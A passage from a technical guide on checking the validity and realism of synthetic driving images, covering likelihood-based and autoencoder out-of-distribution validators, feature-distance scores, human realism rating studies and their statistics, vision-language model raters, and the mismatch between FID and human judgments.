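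−(D/2)(log 2π + s²),

which rises as s² falls. The model's own training data have s² = 1. Foreign data with s² = 0.25 score higher by 0.375 in every dimension, or 1,152 in 3,072 dimensions. The density is greatest at the center, but hardly any training images are there, because random deviations in thousands of dimensions add up to a large distance.

Nalisnick and colleagues reached a similar formula for a restricted version of Glow by approximating the log-likelihood near the mean. The difference between foreign data q and training data p is about

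½ Tr[H(Σq − Σp)],

where H is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the mean and the Σs are covariance matrices. The curvature is negative, so a smaller covariance gives a higher likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 photographs and smaller variances in all three color channels. An image of one constant color did better still, at 0.589 bits.

Fog mixes the light from every object with nearly uniform scattered light. If half the original light gets through, contrast halves and variance falls to a quarter. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced variance by moving pixel values toward mid-gray, likelihood rose. A model trained on clear streets might therefore assign a higher likelihood to a foggy street than to a clear one. Fog also changes the average brightness, which the approximation ignores, so a tester would have to measure fog's effect on likelihood in driving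 images.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) found in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* that the preference for simple images extends well beyond one pair of datasets. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several kinds of network. Smooth, plain images received the highest densities and busy ones the lowest, and PixelCNN++'s ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with how well the images compressed as JPEG files. They then retrained Glow on only the photograph it had rated least likely, and the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original. So the preference doesn't depend on having many simple images in the training set.

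A correction based on compressed file size did not remove it either; the corrected ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with JPEG simplicity. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) instead perturbs each image before scoring it, more strongly the less it resembles a stored bank of training images. This restores the expected order, even when the model receives only noise in place of the image. That suggests the improvement comes mostly from the comparison with the bank, which a tester could make without the likelihood model.

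### Reconstruction error

A variational autoencoder can also give a more direct out-of-distribution score. It trains two networks together: an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of means and variances, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from a sample from the distribution they define. Because the list is much shorter than the image, the networks must learn regularities of the training images, and they are usually less accurate at rebuilding images that lack those regularities.

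For an image x with width W, height H and C color channels, and its reconstruction x′, the error is the average squared difference over all pixel values:

e = (1/WHC) · Σ(x − x′)².

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this error to warn of misbehaviour in a simulated car driving laps of a track. The error was low in sunshine, moderate in light rain, and above the warning cutoff in heavy rain at night, when the car left the road.

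Averaging the error over the image hides mistakes on small objects. A pedestrian 17 pixels wide and 57 tall occupies about 0.1% of a 1,280 by 720 frame. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the decoder is wrong by 0.5 on every one of the pedestrian's pixels, the error rises by less than 0.0003. Thick fog also makes an image easier to reconstruct. If the pixel values of a very foggy image have a standard deviation of 0.1, a decoder that returned only a uniform gray at the image's mean brightness would have an error of only 0.01, which would pass the cutoff calculated below.

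### How DAIV and SelfOracle set a cutoff

Both validators that Riccio and Tonella compared use variational autoencoders trained on the same data as the network under test. They differ mainly in how they turn a score into a decision.

*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) introduces DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation). Its decoder returns a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel, and the score is the probability density of the original image under those values. To choose a cutoff, the tester needs a set of normal images and a set of known anomalies, which are images of the same size that show different things. The tester scores both sets, tries a range of cutoffs, and keeps the one with the highest F-measure, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that are normal) and recall (the share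 of normal images that are accepted). If a cutoff accepts 95 of 100 normal images and 10 of 100 anomalies, precision is 0.905, recall is 0.95, and the F-measure is 0.93.

For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing as anomalies. The resulting cutoff rejected 0.3% of the real digits and accepted 1.42% of the clothing. For house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as anomalies, the cutoff rejected 2.4% of the real house numbers and accepted 6.19% of the photographs. They chose digits and house numbers because models trained on them do not show the likelihood reversal, but a tester who needs street photographs cannot choose a dataset on that basis.

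The anomaly set also largely determines which images the validator rejects. DAIV would probably accept most street images in any weather if the anomalies were indoor photographs, but it would learn to reject dense fog if they were photographs of dense fog.

SelfOracle, the system that Stocco and colleagues built, needs no anomalies. It fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors of normal images. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and the cutoff is the error that normal images exceed with probability ε:

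θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F is the cumulative distribution.

Take a fitted Gamma distribution with shape 4 and scale 0.005, so that the mean error is 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. For shape 4, the probability of an error above x is

e⁻ᵘ(1 + u + u²/2 + u³/6), with u = x/0.005.

At x = 0.050, u is 10 and the probability is 0.0103, so a false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to a cutoff very near 0.050. Some papers give the rate (1 divided by the scale) instead of the scale. Stocco and colleagues' example has shape 15 and rate 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038 and a 1% cutoff of about 0.065.

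The justification for the Gamma distribution assumes that pixel errors are normally distributed. If they were also independent, an image with tens of thousands of pixel values would give a shape parameter in the thousands. A fitted value of 15 means that errors rise and fall together across whole images, so the tester should compare the fitted curve with a histogram before relying on the curve's far tail. In one configuration, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% produced false alarms in 4.2% of the normal driving sequences, and a nominal rate of 1% produced them in 0.3%.

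The choice of method can matter more than the choice of autoencoder. Riccio and Tonella gave both validators the same 100 altered house numbers, all from one generator. SelfOracle, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, accepted 99% of them, while DAIV accepted 51%. Riccio and Tonella explain that the images had features within the range of nearly all the training data, but that DAIV placed half of them closer to its CIFAR-10 anomalies.

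A cutoff for reconstruction error cannot be reliably reused on another dataset, because the errors depend on the images and the autoencoder. Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) make this point about earlier validators in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*. They combine the autoencoder score with twelve others to validate photographs of power-grid equipment with synthetic fog, rain and snow.

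### Distance in the network's own features

An autoencoder scores an image by its pixels, but the network under test may depend on different aspects of the image. The tester can instead measure distance in that network's feature space. The tester runs the training images through the network, stores the vectors from one of its later layers, and computes the same layer's vector for a new image. The score is the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest stored vector. The tester sets a cutoff using held-out real images. With 2,000 of them, setting the cutoff at the 20th-largest distance gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

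In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) apply this nearest-neighbor score to a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. They also try a Gaussian mixture, which represents the stored vectors as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters and scores a new vector by its density under the mixture.

A simpler score is the average similarity to all training images. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compares this score with others, measuring similarity as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The score can fail when the training set has distinct groups. Suppose half the training vectors, from highways, point at 0° and the other half, from city streets, point at 90°. A highway training image has an average similarity of (1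 + 0)/2 = 0.5. A vector at 45°, which isn't close to either group, gets 0.71 and so scores as more typical than any training image. Nearest-neighbor scores and mixtures avoid this problem.

Keser and colleagues take features from large pretrained networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 rather than from the network under test. They conclude that these features, combined with a density model, detect out-of-distribution driving images better than existing methods. A separate feature network can also help a tester tell whether the generator erased a pedestrian or the network under test missed her. If the network under test fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, its features may resemble those of an empty street, and the image then scores as ordinary, just as it would if the generator had erased her.

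### Rare weather scores as unusual

DeepRoad's check rejected real rain images because all its training images were sunny, and any of these scores can reject real fog images for the same reason. Suppose errors on real fog photographs also follow a Gamma distribution with shape 4, but with a scale of 0.01, which makes them twice as large on average as errors on clear photographs.

| False-alarm rate on clear images | Cutoff | Real fog photographs rejected |
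|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.039 | 46% |
| 1% | 0.050 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.080 | 4% |

A cutoff that rejects one in a hundred clear photographs would reject one in four real fog photographs. The rejected fog photographs would be those least like the training data, on which the network under test is most likely to fail.

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in simulated rain, snow, fog and darkness, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. It raised an alarm in 149 of the 196 sequences that came shortly before a crash or a departure from the road, and in 13% of the other sequences under those conditions. A tester who used these alarms to discard invalid images would throw away three quarters of the sequences that led to a failure. Similarly, Keser and colleagues report that the more strictly they filtered out unusual photographs, the better a segmentation network performed on the rest.

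Loosening the cutoff keeps more images of real weather but also admits more bad images, and an autoencoder with varied training data may already admit nearly everything. On ImageNet, both DAIV and SelfOracle accepted all 80 images from the four generators that Riccio and Tonella tested, including some that were an incoherent patchwork. Riccio and Tonella explain that the autoencoders had learned so many edges and textures that they could rebuild almost any image. DAIV's anomaly set of celebrity faces did not help, because the autoencoder rebuilt many of the faces well too. By contrast, the handwritten digits used for training all had a perfectly black background, and both validators rejected many images with slight background noise, although people could still read the digits.

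Street photographs are more like ImageNet images than digits in this respect. An autoencoder trained on photographs of many cities could probably reconstruct an image of a car whose wheels are in the wrong place, because it has learned wheels, bodywork and asphalt separately.

### Separating a change of weather from a change of content

A score that rises because of fog is useless to a tester who added the fog on purpose. A useful score would not respond to the weather but would rise when something in the scene has changed. Researchers call a change in how familiar things look a covariate shift, and the appearance of new kinds of things a semantic shift.

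Researchers disagree about which differences from the training data a detector should flag. *COOkeD* (2025) follows the convention for classifiers, where an image with unfamiliar lighting or style still counts as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to handle it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes a safety engineer's view and treats nightfall, or more fog than the designers planned for, as a shift that matters. Testers therefore can't tell much from a published detection rate unless they know which convention was used.

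Keser and colleagues test the shifts separately and together. All their monitors learn from Cityscapes, a collection of daytime photographs of German streets. They test new content with Lost and Found, which shows real obstacles on roads in similar conditions, and with Cityscapes photographs into which a generative model has painted strange objects. They test weather with sets such as Foggy Cityscapes. One of their measures is the share of shifted images that a monitor still accepts when its cutoff is set to accept 95% of the normal ones. A low share on Foggy Cityscapes means that the score would reject most of the foggy images, which is good for a monitor but bad for a weather tester. A low share on Lost and Found would be good for both uses.

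Foggy Cityscapes consists of clear photographs with computed fog added, so a high score may be due to fog in general or to flaws in the computed fog. Scoring photographs of real fog as well would help show which. Similarly, when a strange object has been painted into an image, a monitor might detect traces of the painting process instead of the object.

Schmidt and colleagues go further and give each shift its own detector. They define a corner case as an image that has almost no probability under the training data. If the weather is new, the whole image changes, so they compute one score for the image from the nearest-neighbor distance or the Gaussian mixture. If an object is new, only part of the image changes, so they look for uncertainty pixel by pixel. For each pixel, the segmentation network outputs a positive number κ for each of K classes, which grows with the evidence for that class,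 and the uncertainty is

u = K / (κ₁ + … + κK).

With 19 classes and every κ equal to 1, the network has no evidence for any class and u is 1. If the κ for "road" rises to 82, u falls to 0.19. A cluster of uncertain pixels suggests an unknown object. To study shifts in weather and objects together, Schmidt and colleagues added fog to Lost and Found, so that each image has both unfamiliar weather and an unfamiliar obstacle. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tries to distinguish shifts even within one type, because different kinds of degradation call for different remedies.

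A tester could adapt this by ignoring the weather score, or recomputing it with real fog photographs as the reference, and then inspecting the images that the pixel detector flags as strange. Recomputing the score is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' definition, under which weather stops being a corner case once the training data include it. However, this option needs a reasonable number of real fog photographs, and thick fog may raise the uncertainty of many pixels at once.

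The pixel detector would be most useful for finding objects that the generator has added or deformed. It is much less likely to detect that a pedestrian has been removed, because every pixel of the remaining sidewalk belongs to a familiar class, and an empty sidewalk in fog is typical of real photographs.

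## Collecting human realism ratings

People can judge whether fog added to a street image looks real and whether a woman at the curb is still there. The meaning of their answers depends on how the tester asks. To set up a study, the tester chooses a question and answer format, picks real images for comparison, recruits and screens raters, decides how many ratings each image needs, and plans the analysis before seeing any answers.

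### Four questions and what their answers measure

| Question | Answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| How realistic is this? | A point on a scale, often 1 to 5 | Opinion of the image's appearance, in degrees |
| Is this real or generated? | One of the two | Whether people can find any sign of generation |
| Which of these two looks more realistic? | One of the two, or "uncertain" | Preference between two versions |
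| What does this show? | A label, or a mark on the image | Whether the content is recognizable, and whether the source label still holds |

A rating scale measures degrees of realism and can be limited to one property. For *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020), people rated only how realistic the rain looked. With a vaguer question, people object for different kinds of reasons. To evaluate AUTOMT, Liang and colleagues showed 15 licensed drivers a source video and its follow-up and asked how realistic the follow-up was, mentioning visual quality and consistency with the original as examples. Drivers had to explain any rating below neutral. One objected that trees had disappeared, another that pedestrians rarely walk in such a place, and others that the video was blurry and unnaturally smooth. Only the last complaint is about a fault in appearance, since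 missing trees are a change of content and an unlikely pedestrian is a rare event that a tester may want.

AUTOMT's 118 follow-up cases received a mean rating of 3.61 out of 5, which combines all of these complaints in one number. The drivers were also judging motion, because a video model had extended each edited frame into a short clip. Liang and colleagues report that 64.5% of cases scored above neutral. No whole number of cases out of 118 gives that percentage, so it is probably the share of individual ratings. If so, a tester can't use it to determine how many of the cases most drivers found realistic.

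*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used a separate ten-point scale for each property. Ten annotators, in two groups, rated videos from driving-scene generators for overall realism, vehicle realism, pedestrian realism, physical plausibility, 3D consistency over time, and behavioral safety. Written criteria define the levels. For example, a pedestrian at level 3 has an intact outline but an unnatural gait or coarse skin, and one at level 7 has natural proportions and coherent motion. The generators ranked differently on different scales. OpenDWM had the highest mean for vehicles (2.76) but came fourth of six for pedestrians, although all the pedestrian means were between 2.29 and 2.41.

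Some of these scales have little to do with appearance. For 3D consistency, annotators compared the boxes around objects with those from the real recording. For behavioral safety, they lowered the score for collisions and illegal crossings, so even a flawless video of a woman stepping in front of a car could score badly. Averaging such a score into a measure of realism would be a mistake.

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, object to asking people for opinions on realism because they may speculate or give the answer they think the researcher wants. They instead measure discrimination accuracy, which is how accurately people can tell generated images from real photographs. Lower accuracy means the generated images are more photorealistic. In their main online experiment, participants correctly judged generated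 images 76% of the time and real ones 74% of the time. The images showed people, from portraits to candid groups, not traffic.

The tester should report accuracy on real and generated images separately. In *HYPE*, Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) showed each rater 50 real and 50 generated images and counted the wrong answers, so an error rate of 50% means that raters did no better than chance. For small face images from the generator StyleGAN, raters were wrong on 62.2% of generated faces and 39.3% of real ones, an overall error rate of 50.7%. They answered "real" for 62.2% of the generated faces and 60.7% of the real ones, so they leaned toward "real" and could hardly tell the two apart.

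The drawback of a discrimination test is that raters can use any flaw to identify a synthetic image. If garbled lettering on a shop sign reveals that a street is synthetic, raters' accuracy will be high even if the fog and the pedestrian are flawless. Having raters score only the fog's realism on a scale would be more useful in that case.

Side-by-side comparison makes small differences easy to notice, but it only ranks the videos against each other. In *SafeMVDrive*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated videos of near-collisions and had 22 participants compare three kinds of video, two at a time, for ten scenes. With three pairs per scene, that gives 3 × 10 × 22 = 660 answers. The preferred video got one point, and an "uncertain" answer gave each video half a point. In one of their two studies, videos of ordinary driving scored 0.601, near-collisions 0.569 and collisions 0.330. The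 three scores would average 0.5 however unrealistic the videos were, because every comparison gives out one point.

All three kinds of video came from the same generator, and participants saw no real footage, so the score of 0.569 can't show how close the near-collision videos were to reality. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues describe the choice as one of visual quality, but participants chose the "more realistic" video and the videos also differed in motion, so the score doesn't reflect appearance alone. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) has a similar limit. People compared two synthetic fog versions of the same driving image and preferred the newer method, especially for distant regions and sky. Their preference helps in choosing a fog generator, but the preferred fog could still look wrong beside a real photograph.

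To test whether a pedestrian is still recognizable after a street image is translated into a foggy one, the tester could ask raters to click on every person they see, without mentioning that pedestrian. Raters should not see the source image first, since knowing where the pedestrian stood would help them recognize a gray smudge as a person. The tester should also include foggy streets with no pedestrians, to identify raters who click on likely spots.

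### Viewing time and image size

People find more flaws when they look for longer. Kamali and colleagues randomized how long each image stayed on the screen:

| Viewing time | Accuracy on generated images |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% |
| 20 seconds | 82% |

The effect was much larger for some images. After viewing one image for a second, 27% of participants recognized it as generated, but 70% did after 20 seconds. More time helped most with objects that could not work, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Accuracy on images with such faults rose by 18 percentage points between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11 points for faults in anatomy or style. Objects with these faults are often away from the main subject, as are most objects in a street scene.

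The timed version of HYPE measures how long people need to see an image to tell whether it is real or generated. Each image appears for between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. The exposure gets shorter when a rater keeps answering correctly and longer after a mistake, until it settles near the shortest time the rater needs. This can separate two good generators, but two poor ones both ended up near the 100-millisecond minimum. For a realism check, unlimited time makes more sense, because a perception network processes the whole image regardless of how long a person would look at it.

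Small images can hide flaws. Raters' error rate for StyleGAN was 50.7% on faces of 64 by 64 pixels, while the highest error rate on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels was 27.6%. The faces came from different collections, so size may not explain the whole difference.

The best size at which to show raters a driving image depends on what they are asked. The networks that Liang and colleagues tested with AUTOMT receive images of 320 by 160 pixels, although some of the source videos are 1,920 by 1,280. Raters who see the full frame may object to flaws that disappear when the image is shrunk for the network. Raters checking whether a pedestrian is visible, however, should see the image at full size. Shrinking is part of the system being tested, so if the pedestrian is clear in the camera image but not in the smaller one, the system is responsible for the loss.

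### Including real photographs

People don't give real photographs perfect realism scores. In the rain-rendering study, each participant rated 42 images, six of them real rain photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the real photographs averaged 0.77 and the best synthetic method averaged 0.68. Without the real photographs, a reader would compare 0.68 with a perfect 1 and overestimate the gap between synthetic and real images. In *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), 77 online participants also rated a mix of real and synthetic rain images, and they rated the real ones most realistic.

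Neither AUTOMT's 3.61 nor the WorldLens scores have this kind of baseline. WorldLens reserves level 10 for real footage, and its generated videos mostly averaged between 2 and 3. If real footage had been mixed in without a label, raters might well have scored it below 10.

The real images should show the same weather as the synthetic ones. If every foggy image in the study is synthetic and every clear one is real, raters can get perfect accuracy by answering "generated" whenever they see fog. Resolution and compression should match too. In a real-or-generated test, no rater should see both a source image and its follow-up, because the repeated scene would be a clue.

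The tester should choose the synthetic images at random from those used in the test. Kamali and colleagues picked 450 images from more than 3,000 for their main experiment. They later generated 482 more from some of the same prompts without selecting among them, and the hand-picked image was harder to detect as synthetic than 84% of these. Automatic filtering can have a similar effect. The 118 AUTOMT cases that drivers rated came only from follow-up cases that had passed its automatic checks. The checks passed 41% of the German cases and 48% of the Californian ones, so the ratings don't describe everything AUTOMT generates.

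### Raters and attention checks

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues required raters to first pass a qualification test by correctly classifying at least 65% of 50 real and 50 generated images. They also paid a small bonus for each correct answer. The test selects people who are good at spotting generated images, which suits a tester who wants to find flaws, but the results won't represent the general public. Licensed drivers may be better at noticing an impossible road layout, but they won't necessarily notice image artifacts.

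A few practice images help as well. Participants in Kamali and colleagues' experiment began by calling 63% of images fake, and this bias shrank after a few images. The experiment also included an obviously generated image as an attention check, and the analysis excluded anyone who took it for real. It also excluded answers where participants ticked a box to say they had seen the image elsewhere.

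An attention check must not bias the ratings being collected. If the tester excludes everyone who gives real fog photographs a low rating, the remaining ratings of real fog will be high by construction. Safer checks use an image with an unmistakable defect, or show a few images twice to see whether the rater answers consistently.

### What a kappa of 0.27 means for one image

Raters agree some of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

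κ = (Pₐ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₐ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two raters each call 60% of images realistic. If they answered independently, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of images. If they actually agree on 65%, kappa is (0.65 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.27. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. The weighted version counts ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. For AUTOMT's realism ratings it was 0.27, which Liang and colleagues call fair agreement.

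If the weights grow with the square of the gap between two ratings, weighted kappa is close to the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between images. Read this way, 0.27 means that 73% of the variation comes from the raters, who have different standards and are not always consistent. A single rating then tells the tester very little about an image, but an average of *k* ratings has a reliability of

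kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ).

The last column below assumes that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point.

| Ratings per image | Reliability of the average | 95% margin of error for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | ±1.67 |
| 3 | 0.53 | ±0.97 |
| 15 | 0.85 | ±0.43 |
| 25 | 0.90 | ±0.33 |

With 15 ratings, an image that averages 3.6 could plausibly have a true average from 3.2 to 4.0. With three ratings, the range is 2.6 to 4.6, which is too wide for deciding whether to accept or reject the image.

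Kappa can be low even when raters are careful, if the images are all about equally good and there is less real difference to agree on. AUTOMT's automatic checks may have lowered kappa this way by removing the worst cases before the drivers saw them.

When the goal is to judge a generator by comparing whole sets of images, a fixed budget is better spent on more images than on more ratings per image. Under the same assumptions, 1,500 ratings give a standard error of 0.056 for the set's average if they cover 100 images with 15 ratings each, but 0.032 if they cover 500 images with three ratings each. More ratings per image are better for judging a particular image.

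### How certain is 57% correct?

Suppose raters in a real-or-generated test are right in 171 of 300 trials, or 57%. If the trials are independent, with a different rater and a different image each time, the 95% interval is

0.57 ± 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43 / 300),

or roughly 51% to 63%. Chance performance of 50% is just outside, so the raters can probably tell the images apart a little.

In practice the 300 answers might come from ten raters with 30 trials each. A sharp-eyed rater is right more often across all 30, so those answers carry less information than answers from 30 different people. If the correlation between two answers from the same rater is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (30 − 1)ρ. Even with ρ = 0.05, the factor is 2.45, and the 300 answers are worth only about 122 independent ones. The interval widens to 48–66%, which now includes chance.

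Zhou, Gordon and colleagues account for repeated answers from the same rater by bootstrapping over raters. They draw 30 raters at random, with replacement, from the original 30, recompute the score, and repeat this 10,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recomputed scores. Each rater's answers stay together, so the interval reflects differences between raters. If many raters see the same images, the tester should resample the images too, because one badly flawed image can produce many correct answers. When they varied the number of raters, the interval's width began to level off at about 30, and a study of that size cost about $60 per generator.

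### When a small difference counts as equivalence

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people recruited on campus to rate the naturalness of 150 simulated and 150 real images. The simulated images came from their benchmark, LanEvil++, which consists of road scenes from the simulator CARLA with shadows, reflections, tire marks and other things that can mislead a lane detector. Participants saw each image for three seconds, then rated it on a five-point scale. The simulated images averaged 3.89 and the real ones 3.98, and the researchers conclude that the simulated images look comparatively natural.

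That is a reasonable description, but a gap of 0.09 doesn't by itself show that the two sets are equivalent. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't show it either, because a study that is too small can miss a large difference. To show equivalence, the tester chooses a margin before collecting ratings. The margin is the largest difference that would not matter. The tester then computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only if the whole interval is inside the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

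For a margin of 0.2 points and the observed difference of 0.09, the result depends on how much the average ratings vary from image to image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report the means but not this variation, so the spreads below are hypothetical.

| Standard deviation between images | Images per set | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference at the 5% level? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
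|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 150 | −0.062 to 0.242 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 150 | −0.005 to 0.185 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.053 to 0.127 | Yes | Yes |

The first two cases both lack a significant difference, but only the second shows equivalence. In the third, the sets differ detectably, but by an amount the tester has decided to ignore.

The margin, meaning the largest acceptable rating gap between synthetic and real images, needs a justification, and a known flaw can provide one. In the rain-rendering study, the best synthetic method scored 0.36 points below real photographs after conversion to a five-point scale. In a follow-up survey, participants indicated that its images conveyed wetness very well but not falling rain. With a margin of 0.5 points, a study could therefore accept images whose falling rain is unconvincing.

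The same approach works for discrimination accuracy. If the margin is 45% to 55%, a result of 51% in 300 independent trials is not enough, because its 90% interval runs from about 46% to 56%.

As with FID, equivalent averages can hide a few bad images. If seven of 150 simulated images scored two points lower than real ones and the other 143 scored the same, the means would differ by only 0.09 points. The tester should also report how many images fall below a chosen rating, and collect enough ratings per image to make that count meaningful.

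### Vision-language models as substitute raters

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and can return a rating with a written reason. It is much cheaper than a panel of people, so several groups have tried it.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues had two driving models, Dolphins and DriveLM, rate the same 300 images. The models' average rating was 4.23 for simulated images and 4.32 for real ones, apparently on the same five-point scale. The gap of 0.09 is identical to the human one, but the models and the human raters could still disagree about nearly every image. Both models are also among those that LanEvil++ is meant to test, and a model that misreads a shadow as a lane marking may be a poor judge of whether the shadow looks natural.

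Liang, Kong and colleagues instead trained a model, WorldLens-Agent, to imitate their annotators. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, on the human scores and written reasons in their 26,808 records. Given a video and the criteria for one scale, WorldLens-Agent returns a score and a short explanation. They report strong alignment with people on videos from a generator absent from its training data, and support this with examples in which the model identifies collisions, floating viewpoints and buildings that pass through each other.

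Examples are weak evidence here because the human scores hardly vary. For overall realism, at least three quarters of the videos from each of the six generators received exactly 2 out of 10. A model that always answered 2 would therefore match people on at least that share of the videos, but its kappa would be zero. Kappa or a correlation across images is thus a better test than the rate of matching scores.

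Such a figure should be compared with how well people agree with each other. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes a model that predicted human realism judgments with 66% accuracy, the same as the agreement rate between human raters. The model was therefore about as good as one additional person. When agreement is at a kappa of 0.27, one person's rating is a poor substitute for the average of 15. Running the model 15 times wouldn't match that average, because the model would tend to repeat the same mistakes, whereas different people's errors partly cancel.

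A tester who wants to use a model to judge realism should compare its rating of each image with the average rating from many people, using generators and weather that were not in the model's training data. The comparison should include real photographs and images with deliberate faults, such as a deleted pedestrian or haze that doesn't thicken with distance. Human ratings are especially important for fog. Ruck and colleagues found no fog image that all three of their model judges rejected, even among those made with simple filters. They take this as a sign that fog is easy to imitate, but the models may instead be accepting unrealistic fog. Only human ratings of the same images could show which explanation is right.

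In *Rain Beyond Streaks*, model judges ranked the rain methods much as people did, but the results depended on the choice of model and prompt, so the study uses the model judges' ratings to complement human ratings. As a compromise, *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* suggests training a model on human judgments and consulting a person only when the model is uncertain. This saves work if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. If the model accepts uniform haze as fog with high confidence, no person would review those images, so the tester should also have people rate a random sample of the high-confidence images.

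## Where the scores and the human ratings disagree

FID can improve while people find the images less realistic, and a validator can reject an image that everyone recognizes. Sometimes the score is flawed, and the tester should replace it. In other cases, the score and the human ratings are both correct because they measure different properties, and the tester needs both.

The most careful comparisons of scores with human ratings used images of handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects, bedrooms and faces. There is less evidence from driving scenes, and most of it comes from generated video, so applying any of these findings to a foggy street photograph requires some extrapolation.

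### Ranking generators by FID and by human error

In the HYPE study, Zhou and colleagues ranked face generators by how often people misjudged their images, then compared this ranking with FID. Perfect agreement would give a rank correlation of −1, because a good generator has a low FID and a high human error rate. The correlation was −0.029 (p = 0.96), but this is weak evidence of disagreement because the comparison used only six sets of scores. With so few, even KID's correlation of −0.609 was not statistically significant.

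Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, ran a much larger experiment. They tested 41 generators, each trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, or a collection of bedroom or face images. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at single images, either generated or from the training set, and gave 207,000 real-or-fake answers. The researchers compared the participants' error rates with 17 automatic metrics. They computed FID from 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, so small samples do not explain the result.

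Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric that used Inception features had a strong correlation with human error, defined as a statistically significant correlation of at least 0.5 in size. On three of the four collections, people had the most trouble telling diffusion images from photographs, yet GANs often had the lower (better) FID. On faces, people found diffusion and GAN images about equally hard to tell from photographs. A tester who uses FID to choose between an older GAN-based fog translator and a diffusion-based editor could therefore pick the less realistic one.

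To find the cause, Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula and changed the feature network. With a large DINOv2 network, the distance again followed the human error rate. A large CLIP network also did much better than Inception, but a smaller one did not. The formula mattered far less than the features on these collections, since the kernel distance ranked the generators almost exactly as the Fréchet distance did when both used the same features.

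They also mapped which parts of an image most influenced the distance. With Inception, these parts were usually outside the face in a face photograph. In a bedroom image, they belonged to a single object, the one that matched Inception's predicted class. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a related finding that FID depends on how the generated images are spread over ImageNet's classes, which makes the score misleading for collections unlike ImageNet.

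FID penalizes a lack of variety, which a rater who sees one image at a time cannot notice. FID and the raters could therefore both have been right if the most realistic generators had produced the least varied images. To test this, Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN was much further from the variety of real photographs than most diffusion models were, but still had a better FID.

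The other possibility was that people mistake unusual photographs for fakes, which would penalize a generator that produces rare scenes. About 13 people judged each real image, and how often they called it fake was unrelated to how rare it was. This is encouraging for using human ratings on images of rare weather, although the experiment did not test weather.

Some disagreement with the human ratings remained with DINOv2, which is appropriate because the distance also reflects how varied the images are. One diffusion model, DiT, has a guided setting that makes its images more convincing but less varied. People mistook the guided images for real more often, but the images had a worse DINOv2 distance. A fog generator that added the same convincing haze to every street could also do well with people and poorly on the DINOv2 distance, and both results would be valid.

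More recent work often reports several distances. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) adds a DINOv2 distance and CMMD to FID because FID's Inception features can be a poor match for human judgments. SeFi-Image, one of the generators it tests, works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so CMMD is the more independent check there. For this generator on COCO, the paper's own method had the lowest DINOv2 distance, but two alternatives had lower CMMDs (0.559 and 0.579, against 0.602). A tester should avoid scoring a generator with the feature network it was built on.

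### A deliberately worse generator with a better FID

Jayasumana and colleagues compared two versions of Muse, a text-to-image generator that refines each image in steps, knowing in advance which version was better. The full version used 24 steps for the basic image and eight to enlarge it, and the worse version stopped after 20 and three, respectively. Both versions generated an image for each of 1,633 prompts from the same random seed, so the two images in a pair differed in quality rather than content. Three raters chose the better-looking image in each pair, and the majority decided.

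| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
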